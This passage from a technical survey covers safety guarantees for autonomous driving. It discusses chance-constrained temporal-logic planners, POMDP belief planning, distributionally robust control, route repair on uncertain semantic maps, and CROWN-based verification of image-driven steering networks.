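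### The driving studies

Sadigh and Kapoor simulated a car that turns right at a red light while another car approaches. Each car's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner computes steering and acceleration for the next 2 seconds. It receives the other car's exact position and heading, but the speed has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.4, in the simulation's own units. At every instant, there must be at least one direction (ahead, behind, left or right) in which the other car has at least an 80% probability of being at least 0.4 units away.

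The speed error gives the predicted position a standard deviation of 0.4t after t seconds. At the end of the 2-second horizon, the 80% threshold therefore adds a margin of 0.67 to the required 0.4. The ego vehicle waited when Sadigh and Kapoor included the speed error, but turned in front of the other car when they set it to zero. They do not report how often the vehicle broke the rule over repeated runs, and a permitted risk of one in five is far too high for a real junction.

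Each planning step took up to 2 seconds on a 2.3 GHz processor, twenty times the 0.1 seconds available. A follow-up by Dey, Kapoor and Sadigh (2016) adds fast random sampling of paths so the planner can run in real time. The optimisation assumes that every "always" rule holds beyond the 2-second horizon. Unlike the fail-safe trajectories in the previous section, it does not guarantee that the car will still have a permitted plan when the horizon moves on.

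Jha and colleagues ran three studies with C2TL. In the first, a simple vehicle steers around an obstacle between walls whose positions are uncertain, a kind of map error covered in a later section. The planner chose the longer route because the shorter one would have exceeded the risk limit.

The second study concerns a car passing a lorry that may move into its lane. If the lorry does so while the car is behind it, the car should brake, and if the car is already ahead, it should accelerate. When the two are side by side, the car can do nothing, so no plan is safe in every case. The planner can at best keep the time alongside short. The uncertainty is about when the lorry will change lanes, not about where it is.

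In the third study, the car must use the oncoming lane to get past a blockage in its own, and the speed of the oncoming car is uncertain. With the original noise, the planner had the car speed up and pass first, but with ten times the standard deviation, it had the car slow down and let the other car go by.

| Scenario | Permitted risk | Computing time | Violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
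| right turn at a red light (PrSTL) | 20% per condition | under 2 s per step | not reported |
| uncertain walls (C2TL) | 0.1% | 4.1 s | none in 10,000 runs |
| uncertain walls, looser limit (C2TL) | 1% | not reported | 8 in 10,000 runs |
| passing a lorry (C2TL) | 1.5% | 5.8 s | 0.04% |
| using the oncoming lane (C2TL) | 0.01% | about 4 s | not reported |

An earlier method needed 25.2 seconds for the uncertain walls. Jha and colleagues also compared C2TL with a planner that searches by random sampling. The sampling planner's computing time rose sharply as the permitted risk fell, because it takes many samples to observe rare failures. C2TL's time barely changed, since a smaller ε only changes the number z in the formula. Given the same computing time as C2TL, the sampling planner exceeded the tighter risk limits.

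The observed violation rates are 12 to 38 times lower than the limits, so the translation is conservative. But the simulations drew their random errors from the same distributions the planner used, so they confirm the calculation only for those distributions and do not test whether a real sensor's errors follow them.

Sadigh and Kapoor's other example shows how much such a guarantee depends on the estimate behind it. A small drone must stay below a ceiling with 95% probability, according to a classifier that it trains on its own readings as it flies. At first the classifier placed the ceiling too high, so a plan that met the 95% requirement passed through the real ceiling. Later readings corrected the estimate before the drone got there. A car that misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic may have to commit to a maneuver before any correction arrives.

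### How risk accumulates

A rule that holds with 99.9% probability at each instant is weaker than one that holds for the whole manoeuvre with 99.9% probability. Suppose the car takes ten readings a second during its five-second lane change and stays exactly at the 33.1 m limit. At each of the 50 readings, the probability that the true gap is below 30 m is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the probability that the gap falls below 30 m at least once is 4.9%. If the sensor makes the same error throughout, that probability is still 0.1%.

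The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can use this rule, called the union bound or Boole's inequality. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000 over 50 instants, the car can allow 1 in 50,000 at each, which raises the margin from 3.1 m to 4.1 m. The extra metre is unnecessary if the errors barely change from one reading to the next.

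Dividing the permitted risk equally can also rule out a plan that meets the total limit. In the first section, the gap at one-second intervals was 38, 36, 33, 34, 35 and 35 m. If these are measurements with a standard deviation of 1 m and the total permitted risk is 1.5 in 1,000, equal shares require a margin of 3.5 m at each instant, so the 33 m reading fails. Yet the actual risks add up to only 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all from that reading. The algorithm of Jha and colleagues starts with equal shares, then moves some of the unused risk from conditions that are easily met to those that constrain the plan. In one test with a total risk of 1%, the path became 6% shorter after four rounds, which took 119 seconds.

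Another option is to put a single probability on the whole specification, as *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper contrasts this with languages such as PrSTL and C2TL, which attach probabilities to individual conditions.

Even a limit on the probability of error over a whole manoeuvre applies only to that manoeuvre. A car that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 every five seconds does so 720 times an hour, which permits 0.72 violations an hour on average. If the violations are independent, the probability of at least one in an hour is 51%. The actual rate would be lower if the planner were as cautious as in the C2TL simulations or if the car often had room to spare.

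The harm from a violation depends on what the rule protects. Under the Gaussian model, a true gap that breaks the 30 m rule at the 33.1 m limit is only 28 cm too short on average. A designer could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of violating that rule and require a far smaller chance of violating a 5 m minimum gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a limit of one death in 10⁹ hours. Applying that rate to violations would allow each five-second manoeuvre a violation probability of about 1.4 in a trillion. Over 50 instants, the Gaussian formula gives a margin of just 7.5 m for this probability.

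### Planning with beliefs

The planners above take the current distribution as given and add a margin. A car can also reduce its uncertainty by waiting for another measurement or by moving to where it can see better. Planning these actions requires a model of how future measurements will change the car's estimate.

A Markov decision process is the usual model for random systems with a finite number of states. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the car does not know the state and only receives readings whose probabilities depend on the state. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after every reading using Bayes' rule, and chooses actions that minimise the expected cost.

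In the overtaking game from the section on controllers generated from traffic rules, a single missed detection of the oncoming car made the ego vehicle pull out into a collision. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% probability that a car occupies the dangerous stretch of the oncoming lane. The detector misses a car in 1% of readings and never reports one that isn't there. For simplicity, the other car does not move between readings. After one clear reading, the probability that the stretch is occupied is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1%. After a second clear reading, it is about 1 in 10,000.

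Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and each round of waiting a penalty of 1. Pulling out after the first clear reading has an expected penalty of about 9.9. Waiting for one more reading and then pulling out if it is clear has an expected penalty of about 1.1, so the car waits. After the second clear reading, the expected penalty is 0.1 for pulling out and at least 1 for waiting, so the car goes.

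If the penalty for a collision is only 100 points, however, pulling out after the first reading has an expected penalty of 0.99, slightly less than waiting, so the car pulls out despite a 1% risk of a crash. Solving a POMDP gives the best trade-off for the penalties its designer chose, but it guarantees that the risk stays below a stated limit only if the designer adds that limit as a constraint.

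In 2017, Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer modelled driving through junctions without traffic lights as a POMDP and solved it by sampling possible futures. In simulation, their planner did better on measures of both safety and efficiency than a rule with fixed thresholds. Sampling is common because a POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing the best action for every one is impractical for all but small problems.

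Other researchers have included beliefs in the specification. *Control with probabilistic signal temporal logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) extends STL to tasks defined over beliefs about the states of targets. In Gaussian distribution temporal logic, conditions refer to the mean and covariance of the estimate, so a specification can require the car to bring the standard deviation of its estimated position below 30 cm before it enters a junction. Neither PrSTL nor C2TL can express this requirement directly.

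### When errors do not follow the bell curve

The main objection to these methods is that real perception errors are neither Gaussian nor independent from one frame to the next. Real errors differ most from a Gaussian distribution in the tails, which are so thin in the Gaussian that a little extra margin seems to make the risk very small. Suppose that once in 10,000 readings the software measures the gap to the wrong car and overstates it by 10 m. The standard deviation of the errors rises only from 1 m to 1.005 m. Under a Gaussian model, an error would exceed the 7.5 m margin about once in 36 trillion readings, but with these mistakes it does so about once in 10,000.

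Sadigh and Kapoor reply that the Gaussian assumption is not too restrictive, since standard techniques can approximate other distributions by Gaussian ones. But such an approximation can be good near the middle of a distribution and wrong by many orders of magnitude in the tail, which determines the risk.

The union bound holds for dependent errors, but software usually combines successive readings into one estimate before applying the chance constraint, and dependence between frames makes that estimate less accurate. If the software averages ten independent readings with a standard deviation of 1 m, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 m, and a margin of about 1 m gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. If all ten readings share the same error, perhaps because of a badly calibrated camera, averaging does not reduce it and the risk is 16%. Dependence also affects the belief calculation. If a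 detector that has missed a car has a 20% chance of missing it again, two clear readings leave a risk of 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the misses were independent.

Distributionally robust methods address the first part of the objection by not assuming a single distribution. The designer specifies an ambiguity set of distributions that could be the true one, and the controller must meet its risk limit for the worst of them. The result depends heavily on the choice of set. If the set contains every distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m, Cantelli's inequality gives a margin of 31.6 m for a risk of 1 in 1,000 at a single instant. The distribution that requires this margin puts one reading in a thousand 31.6 m off and the rest almost exactly right. A car keeping this margin would rarely find a gap to move into.

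A common alternative is a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is roughly the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) assumes that the true distribution lies in such a ball and treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any distribution in it. This resembles the game between car and traffic in reactive synthesis, except that the opponent chooses a distribution instead of a move.

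For the lane change, with the Gaussian as the nominal distribution and the same permitted risk of 1 in 1,000, the margin is 4.4 m for a radius of 1 mm and 13.4 m for a radius of 1 cm. The margin grows this much because an average shift of 1 cm lets the opponent move one reading in a thousand by 10 m while leaving the rest unchanged. The right radius is hard to know, and *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) criticises fixed radii for making a car overly cautious even when its perception is reliable.

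One approach uses an ambiguity set whose size depends on the perception system's confidence. A neural network estimates an obstacle's position and also outputs a distribution over the possible mean and variance of its error. The set contains the Gaussians whose mean and variance fall within a region of chosen probability, so it grows when the network has little evidence. The controller then limits the conditional value at risk, here the average over the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes. Unlike a chance constraint, this measure accounts for how badly the rule is broken.

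The margin in their formula is half the width of the interval for the mean plus, at this risk level, 3.37 times the largest standard deviation. If the mean is known to within 10 cm and the standard deviation is at most 1 m, the margin is 3.5 m. If the mean is known only to within 50 cm and the standard deviation could be as high as 1.5 m, the margin is 5.6 m.

Ham and Ahn report that in CARLA, a driving simulator, the car drove efficiently when perception uncertainty was low and cautiously when it was high. The method handles only stationary obstacles so far, and its set of distributions contains only Gaussians. If the network assigns low uncertainty to a wrong estimate, the set is small and in the wrong place.

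Bahari Kordabad and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and work from recorded samples of the disturbance. They put a Wasserstein ball around the samples and replace the chance constraint on an STL formula with a condition on an average, which is easier to compute. One version applies if the disturbances rarely push the formula's score far from its mean. The other uses the conditional value at risk. The guarantee has two confidence levels, one for the formula and one for the samples being representative. The second rises with more data. Other road users may move anywhere within given tubes, which can be built from data using conformal prediction, a statistical method covered in a later section.

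The disturbance in this method acts on the car's motion, and the controller knows the starting state exactly. To apply the method to a car with noisy sensors, the formula would also have to include the error in the state estimate. Assumptions about motion are also hard to drop. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), which extends distributionally robust planning to nonlinear systems, notes that most existing chance-constrained planners still assume linear or linearised motion and Gaussian uncertainty.

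## Planning when the map is uncertain

The planners in the previous section assign probabilities mainly to distances and speeds, and mostly assume the map is correct. But roadworks may have closed a lane since the last survey. Software may mistake a parked van in a camera image for a barrier, or place a stop line two metres from its true position. Even if the map is right, the car's estimated position on it may be wrong.

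These errors affect different parts of a proof. A closed lane removes a move that the plan relies on. A misplaced or mislabelled object makes a proposition such as "at the stop line" true in the wrong place. An error in the vehicle's estimated position shifts every map-based proposition, even when the map is correct. Researchers have mostly studied the three problems separately and with small robots.

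### Repairing a plan when the road layout is different

A synthesised plan refers to a graph of road cells. If the car finds cones in one cell, the software could delete the cell and repeat the whole synthesis, but the graph it has to search can grow exponentially with the length of the LTL formula. In *Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments*, Livingston, Murray and Burdick (2012) instead patch the old strategy locally. They start from a game like the ones in the section on controllers generated from traffic rules. Here the layout is uncertain but fixed. When some cells turn out to be unreachable, the method solves a small game around them, in which the robot must get back to a state where the old strategy still works, whatever the opponent does.

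*Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, 2013) repairs a fixed route, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose a road has two lanes of five cells each, and the car can move one cell forward or change lanes within a column.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
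| Right lane | R1, start | R2 | R3 | R4, passenger | R5, destination |

The task is to collect the passenger and then reach R5. The software searches a product automaton, a graph in which each node pairs a cell with the progress made on the task, so R5 with the passenger and R5 without the passenger are different nodes. The first route is R1, R2, R3, R4, R5.

At R2 the car detects cones in R3, so the software deletes every edge that leads into R3. Guo and colleagues prove that the old route remains valid exactly when it uses none of the deleted edges. The old route uses the edge from R2 to R3, so the software searches from R2 for a path to any later node on that route. It finds L2, L3, L4, R4 and keeps the rest of the old route. The path L2, L3, L4, L5, R5 also avoids the cones, but it reaches R5 without the passenger, so it ends at a node that is not on the old route. If the cones had been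 in L3, the old route would have used none of the deleted edges, and the software would not have needed to search.

If no such bridge exists, the method runs a full search from the current node, so it finds a valid route whenever the updated graph contains one. The method takes the first bridge it finds, which may be long, but Guo and colleagues note that a minimum-cost search could replace this step.

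In one simulation, a robot had to keep visiting three corners of a six-by-six grid without hitting obstacles, starting with a map that showed none. The product automaton had 144 nodes. The first batch of sensor information deleted 324 edges, and ten short searches repaired the route. Repairing it after the second batch took 13 searches. On a smaller map with 12 regions, two of the three updates left the route intact. All computations finished within a second on a desktop computer.

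The theorem requires that the workspace be static, that the robot learn of a blocked cell before entering it, and that each connection and label change at most once. Because of this last condition, a false detection of cones would permanently close R3. The repaired route in the example runs through the left lane, which may carry oncoming traffic. Guo and colleagues set aside information about moving objects, so their theorem does not cover that traffic. Handling it requires a reactive strategy, as in the game of Livingston and colleagues.

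Cones in both lanes would make the task impossible. For such cases, *Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues, 2016) splits the specification into a safety part, which stays mandatory, and a remainder, which the robot fulfils as far as it can. *LTL-D* (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also separates failures that replanning can fix from those that require a relaxed task, and updates the plan incrementally in both cases.

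### Planning on a map of probabilities

Repair methods treat each observation as a fact. In *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps* (2015), Fu, Atanasov and colleagues instead plan on a map that includes uncertainty. A semantic map lists what objects are and where they are. Robots can build one with semantic SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimates the map and the robot's position on it together. This gives each object, called a landmark, a Gaussian distribution for its position and a probability for each class it might belong to. Fu and colleagues use the position distributions and assume the classes are known.

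The tasks are written in co-safe LTL, the part of linear temporal logic (LTL) whose formulas can be satisfied by a finite drive, whatever the car does afterward. "Eventually reach the car park" is co-safe because the task is complete once the car arrives. "Never leave the road" is not, because the car could still leave the road later.

Ideally, a planner would weigh the length of a route against its probability of failure, but Fu and colleagues consider that problem intractable. In their method, the designer fixes a confidence level δ, and the planner looks for the shortest route that reaches it, even if a longer route would be more likely to succeed.

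Suppose a bus stop is estimated to be 100 m along the road, with a standard deviation of 1 m. With 95% probability, its true position is within 1.96 m of the estimate. If the car must halt within 3 m of the stop, the planner accepts only halting points that are within 3 m of every possible stop position in that interval. The car must therefore halt within 1.04 m of the 100 m mark. If the standard deviation is 2 m, the interval extends 3.92 m on each side of the estimate, and no halting point qualifies. If the car must instead keep more than 3 m away from the stop, a standard deviation of 1 m means it must stay more than 4.96 m from the estimate.

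Wherever the planner is unsure whether a condition holds, it records nothing, and progress on the task doesn't change. This is harmless when the task is to reach places in a given order, because an unrecorded visit can't undo progress. It could be harmful for a rule like "do not enter B before A", because the car might enter B without the planner recording it. The main theorem therefore covers only reaching and ordering tasks, but the designer can add safety rules through the stricter test.

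With the uncertainty reduced to one confidence region, the planner can use A*, a standard shortest-path search. If the planner finds no route, the designer must lower δ or give up the task.

The theorem gives the probability of success as δ, but the proof supports "at least δ", since a route may also succeed on maps outside the region. More importantly, the region must cover all relevant landmarks together. In the paper's small example, two landmarks each have a 95% region. If the errors are independent, both landmarks are inside their regions only about 90% of the time. With ten landmarks, this falls to about 60%.

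Fu and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to visit several shapes in order. At δ = 0.5, the robot visited a triangle whose position was quite uncertain. At δ = 0.95, it went instead to another triangle, 13 m from the first, whose position was better known, and the route had a higher cost. Fu and colleagues do not report computing times. The map stays fixed during the drive, and the robot moves without error.

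### Updating the map on the way

Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, allow landmarks' classes to be uncertain as well as their positions, and update the map during the mission. Their specifications contain conditions such as "within 2 m of a person, with probability at least 0.9". For each landmark, the software multiplies the probability that the landmark is within 2 m by the probability that it is a person, then compares the largest product with 0.9. If no landmark has more than a 0.85 probability of being a person, the condition is false however close the robot gets, even to two such landmarks side by side, because the software does not combine their probabilities.

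Like the chance constraints in the previous section, these conditions are easy to misstate when negated. In one mission, a drone must reach a person without coming within 0.2 m of a pole. The formula for avoiding the pole is "not (within 0.2 m of a pole with probability at least 0.8)", which permits a route that is within 0.2 m of a pole with probability 0.79. A safety rule in another experiment has the same form, although the text describes it as keeping away with probability above 0.8. For a single landmark, that would require a threshold of 0.2 inside the negation.

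The planner grows a tree of possible futures. Each node holds the robots' positions, a predicted map and the progress on the task. The software repeats these steps:

1. Pick a node and a motion at random, favouring those that bring the task closer to completion.
2. Discard the motion if it hits a known wall.
3. Predict how much the measurements taken at the new position will reduce the uncertainty about nearby landmarks.
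4. Update the progress on the task, and discard the node if it breaks the formula.

The planner can make the prediction in step 3 because, in a Kalman filter with linear measurements, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the robot measures and not on the reading. Suppose the bus stop's position has a standard deviation of 2 m. A car at the estimated position has only a 68% probability of being within 2 m of the true one, so no plan on the current map can meet a threshold of 0.9. A measurement with a variance of 2 m² reduces the standard deviation to 1.15 m and raises the probability to 92%. A plan that passes a spot with a view of the bus stop before halting is therefore valid. The planner cannot predict which way the estimate will move or what the camera will recognise, so it keeps the estimated positions and class probabilities at their current values.

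During the mission, the software replans only if the updated map shows that the robot can no longer take the next planned step of the task. The mission ends when the estimated map satisfies the formula, even though the real world may not.

Kantaros and colleagues prove that if a valid plan exists for the current map, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, and the cost of the plan approaches the optimum. The result assumes:

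- known geometry, such as walls
- static landmarks, with a known number of them and a prior distribution for each
- a known sensor model that is linear in the landmark positions, with Gaussian noise
- a finite set of motions

The theorem applies to the search and does not guarantee that the mission succeeds. New measurements can leave the robots without any valid plan. The robots can also break a rule before they know it applies, for example when they must stay 2 m from poles but can detect them only at shorter range. The probabilities apply to single conditions, so a mission with ten independent conditions, each met with probability 0.9, could succeed only about 35% of the time.

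### How fast the planner runs

In the largest tests, simulated ground robots carried out a search-and-rescue task in which they had to be within 0.2 m of assigned landmarks with probability 0.75. Each robot could measure distances only up to 1 m. The table gives the time to the first valid plan, without replanning.

| Robots | Landmarks | 0.1 s per motion step | 0.5 s per motion step |
|---|---|---|---|
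| 1 | 15 | 0.66 min | 0.12 min |
| 1 | 30 | 0.88 min | 0.21 min |
| 20 | 30 | 10.3 min | 2.7 min |
| 100 | 30 | 38.4 min | 20.6 min |

These times depend on sampling that favours promising motions. With uniform sampling, the planner did not solve the same problems within three hours. The range sensors in this test also break the assumption of linear measurements, so the software used an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

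The drone flew its mission in a simulated city of 150 by 150 m. In the initial map, both landmarks were about 5 m off and the most likely class for the pole was "person". The drone flew towards the pole, corrected its map on the way, and reached the person after replanning five times. When the initial positions were at most 1 m off and the most likely classes were correct, it never had to replan.

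With one to four poles, total planning time averaged between 1 and 2 seconds in the Gazebo simulator and between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds outside it. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m during planning in the first case and 1.4 to 4.2 m in the second.

### Travelling further to see more

Taking measurements before acting can lengthen a route, but it did not in the only direct comparison by Kantaros and colleagues. On a map with fairly certain positions, their planner found a 46 m route, and an earlier planner that ignores future measurements found a 47 m route. On a less certain map, their planner found a route in 4.8 seconds, while the earlier one found none because no position met the required probability.

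Exploration can take up most of a task when the robot starts with no landmarks on its map. In a 10 by 10 m area with known walls, a ground robot had to find a resource centre and then an injured person. It treated the edge of the explored area as if it held uncertain landmarks, which drew it towards unseen parts. It found both targets by step 335 and finished the task at step 435, so exploration took 77% of the time. To avoid breaking rules on the way, the robot can keep clear of a region around each detected object of a forbidden class, but this doesn't protect it from objects it has yet to detect.

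Better hints about where to look can shorten the search. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) plan tasks such as "go to region 1, then region 2" when the robot has only probabilities for where the regions are, and update the plan as the robot learns more. According to *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026), temporal-logic planners have either treated information gathering abstractly or explored using geometry alone. Other robots use vision-language models, which link images and text, to guess where an object is, but they search for one object at a time.

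### A correct map and an uncertain position

If the car's estimated position is 1 m too far left, every lane line and stop line on the map is displaced by the same amount, so adding more lines does not average out the error. The effect of a heading error grows with distance. If the estimated heading is one degree off, a car 100 m ahead appears 1.75 m to the side of its true position, which is half a lane. A misaligned map has the same effect, and in the Urban Challenge qualification it caused Alice's planner to enter a failure mode.

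A planner can represent the car's position as a probability distribution and choose routes that narrow it. Tumova and colleagues illustrate this with a robot moving on a plane with light areas, where measurements are accurate, and dark areas, where they are noisy. The robot must reach two goals in order while keeping the risk of entering forbidden areas below a limit. The specification's score rises as uncertainty about the robot's position falls, so the best trajectory passes through light areas.

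A second specification refers to the uncertainty itself, which formulas in Gaussian distribution temporal logic can do. The robot may not leave its starting area until the total variance of its estimate is below a threshold, and it must drive slowly whenever the variance is above that threshold.

How far a car must detour to locate itself depends on the probability threshold it must meet. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide must stay inside a 3.5 m lane with 99% probability, and its sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. When centered, it has 85 cm of clearance on each side, which gives a 91% probability of being inside the lane. One independent reading from a roadside landmark, also with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, raises this to 98.4%, and a second raises it to 99.7%. If the direct road has one landmark and a road 300 m longer has two, the car must take the longer road to meet the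 99% threshold. With a 98% threshold, it could take the direct road.

The light-dark example uses a Gaussian belief, which cannot represent every kind of uncertainty about position. For example, a car's position on a motorway may be well known except for which of two lanes it is in. The true belief then has two peaks 3.5 m apart, but a single Gaussian fitted to it has its mean on the line between the lanes, where the car almost certainly is not.

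### What changes on a real road

None of these planning results comes from tests of a car on a road. Guo and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Kantaros and colleagues all used simulated robots or drones, and the light-dark example is a calculation for a point moving in a plane.

Moving traffic violates the assumptions behind several of the guarantees. Guo and colleagues let a cell change only once, whereas passing cars block and clear it repeatedly. Kantaros and colleagues rely on static landmarks, so their measurements stay useful, but the measured position of a moving vehicle goes out of date as soon as the car loses sight of it. The car can therefore drive to a better viewpoint and later act on what it saw there when the object is a bus stop, but not when it is an oncoming lorry.

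A designer could use these planners for the fixed parts of the scene and the worst-case checks described earlier for traffic. The combination would still not guarantee that the car completes its task, because a fail-safe manoeuvre can take it off its planned route, and no theorem here ensures that a valid plan exists from where it stops.

Research on road vehicles has concentrated on the map itself. *SceneEdited* (2025), a city-scale benchmark, tests software that updates an outdated three-dimensional map from current camera images. It scores the updated map by its geometric distance from the true map, using several measures. One of these, the Chamfer distance, is an average, so it can hide a dangerous error. If 1% of the points are 3.5 m off and the rest are exact, the average error is 3.5 cm. The Hausdorff distance measures the largest error, which is closer to the bound that a proof needs.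 Neither distance changes when an existing lane becomes a bus lane, because the lane's position stays the same.

*RTMap* (2025) localises a vehicle on an existing map, detects changes such as altered lanes and construction zones, and attaches probability densities to the map it builds. Planners like that of Fu and colleagues need this kind of probabilistic map, but with landmarks rather than lane lines. On a road that no mapping vehicle has driven, *RTMap* envisages only basic functions such as lane centring and automatic emergency braking. A rule such as "turn left at the second junction" would have no mapped junctions to refer to there.

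## Proofs that run through the neural network

The guarantees so far start from a state estimate, a belief or a map, and take the software that produces it as given. Self-driving cars mostly use neural networks to interpret camera images, and some developers train a single network to turn images directly into steering commands, which they call end-to-end driving. The earlier proofs exclude by assumption the case where the network fails to detect a car that is clearly visible in the image. A proof that included the network could cover that case.

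### Why images resist proof

To verify a neural network, a tool needs a set of inputs and a condition on the output. If the input is the distance to the car ahead, the set is easy to state, for example all distances from 0 to 60 m. For a camera, the set would have to be all images that show a car, and nobody has a formula for that. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a correct answer for every image with a car 5 m ahead. Those images vary with the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road.

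Images also have too many dimensions for verifiers to split every input, which is how they often sharpen a result: they divide an input's range in two and treat the halves separately. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Splitting the range of each of those 128 pixels once would give about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes to check.

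Many studies instead start from a single image and let every pixel change by a small amount. This can prove that a network tolerates noise, but not that it still works at night. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set of images wide enough to include one of the same road at night also includes images that no camera could take.

### Bound propagation with two neurons

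The networks in this section consist mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bound propagation takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output for those inputs.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, the fog strength s between 0 and 1, and its output y is the steering error in degrees:

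- h₁ = max(0, 2s)
- h₂ = max(0, 4s − 2)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The error is 0 with no fog and 2 − 2 = 0 in full fog, so test drives in those two conditions would show no error, but at s = 0.5 the error is 1 degree.

The simplest method tracks only the range of each unit. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 2. This range is correct but loose because it allows h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0. In fact, h₁ reaches 2 only in full fog, where h₂ is also 2.

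The CROWN method bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of s. Here h₁ equals 2s exactly. The sum inside h₂ ranges from −2 to 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2s, the line joining its two end values. Therefore y lies between 2s − 2s = 0 and 2s − 0 = 2s, which bounds it between 0 and 2.

Splitting the fog range at s = 0.5 makes the result exact. Below that point, h₂ is zero and y = 2s. Above it, h₂ is 4s − 2 and y = 2 − 2s. In both halves, y stays between 0 and 1. If the car tolerates an error of 1.5 degrees, the first two calculations are inconclusive, and the third proves that the error stays within the limit.

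In larger networks the bounds get looser with each layer, and methods that give tighter bounds take longer. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) compared such methods on two seconds of simulated braking behind a stopped car. Simple ranges took 0.13 seconds and left an uncertainty of 1.96 m in the safety score. CROWN took 98 seconds and reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 m. A faster variant took 1.85 seconds and left 0.62 m.

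### Steering in conditions nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to end-to-end steering in the CARLA simulator. They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, and trained two small networks for each. One network learned only from images taken in clear conditions, and the other also learned from images taken in fog, at night and in low sun. The car has one camera and drives at a constant 32 km/h, and the network controls only the steering.

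At regular points along each road, they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier therefore has one unknown per view instead of the thousands of pixel values the network reads (7,056 for the highway networks). It splits the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds how far the steering can differ from its value on the clear image.

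The result needs a limit to compare with. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. The limit follows in four steps:

1. At speed v and wheelbase L, a steering error δ (in radians) turns the car at a rate of vδ/L.
2. After t seconds the heading is off by vδt/L, so the car drifts sideways at v²δt/L.
3. After T seconds it has drifted v²T²δ/(2L).
4. Setting this equal to 0.668 m, with v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, gives δ = 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees.

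T is the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, rather than deriving it from the physics. They reused the same value on the arterial. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s and the same T it would be about eleven times smaller.

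They compared the limit with the average steering change over a whole lap, because a test of the single worst frame had rejected networks that drive well. The table compares the outcome of the proof with simulated laps. It leaves out clear conditions, where the steering change is zero by definition.

| Road and training images | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | kept lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
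| Highway, all four conditions | 15,456 | kept lane, proved | kept lane, proved | kept lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all four conditions | 101,888 | kept lane, not proved | kept lane, not proved | kept lane, proved |

Proof and simulation agree in ten of twelve cases, and no network that passed the proof left its lane. In the other two cases, the network failed the proof but stayed in its lane, because the proof allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every point of the road, while each simulated lap keeps it constant. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength that push the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so both rejections were correct for the wider range of conditions that the proof covers.

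One calculation on the arterial covers 133 views. Trying ten strengths at each view would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. The verifier can treat each view separately, because the worst average is the average of the worst values at each view. At 16 pieces per view, there are 2,128 small problems, which take a few minutes to solve.

The most interesting results concern the arterial network trained only on clear images. Its average error is 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. At intermediate strengths the error exceeds the limit, reaching 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the errors at intermediate strengths.

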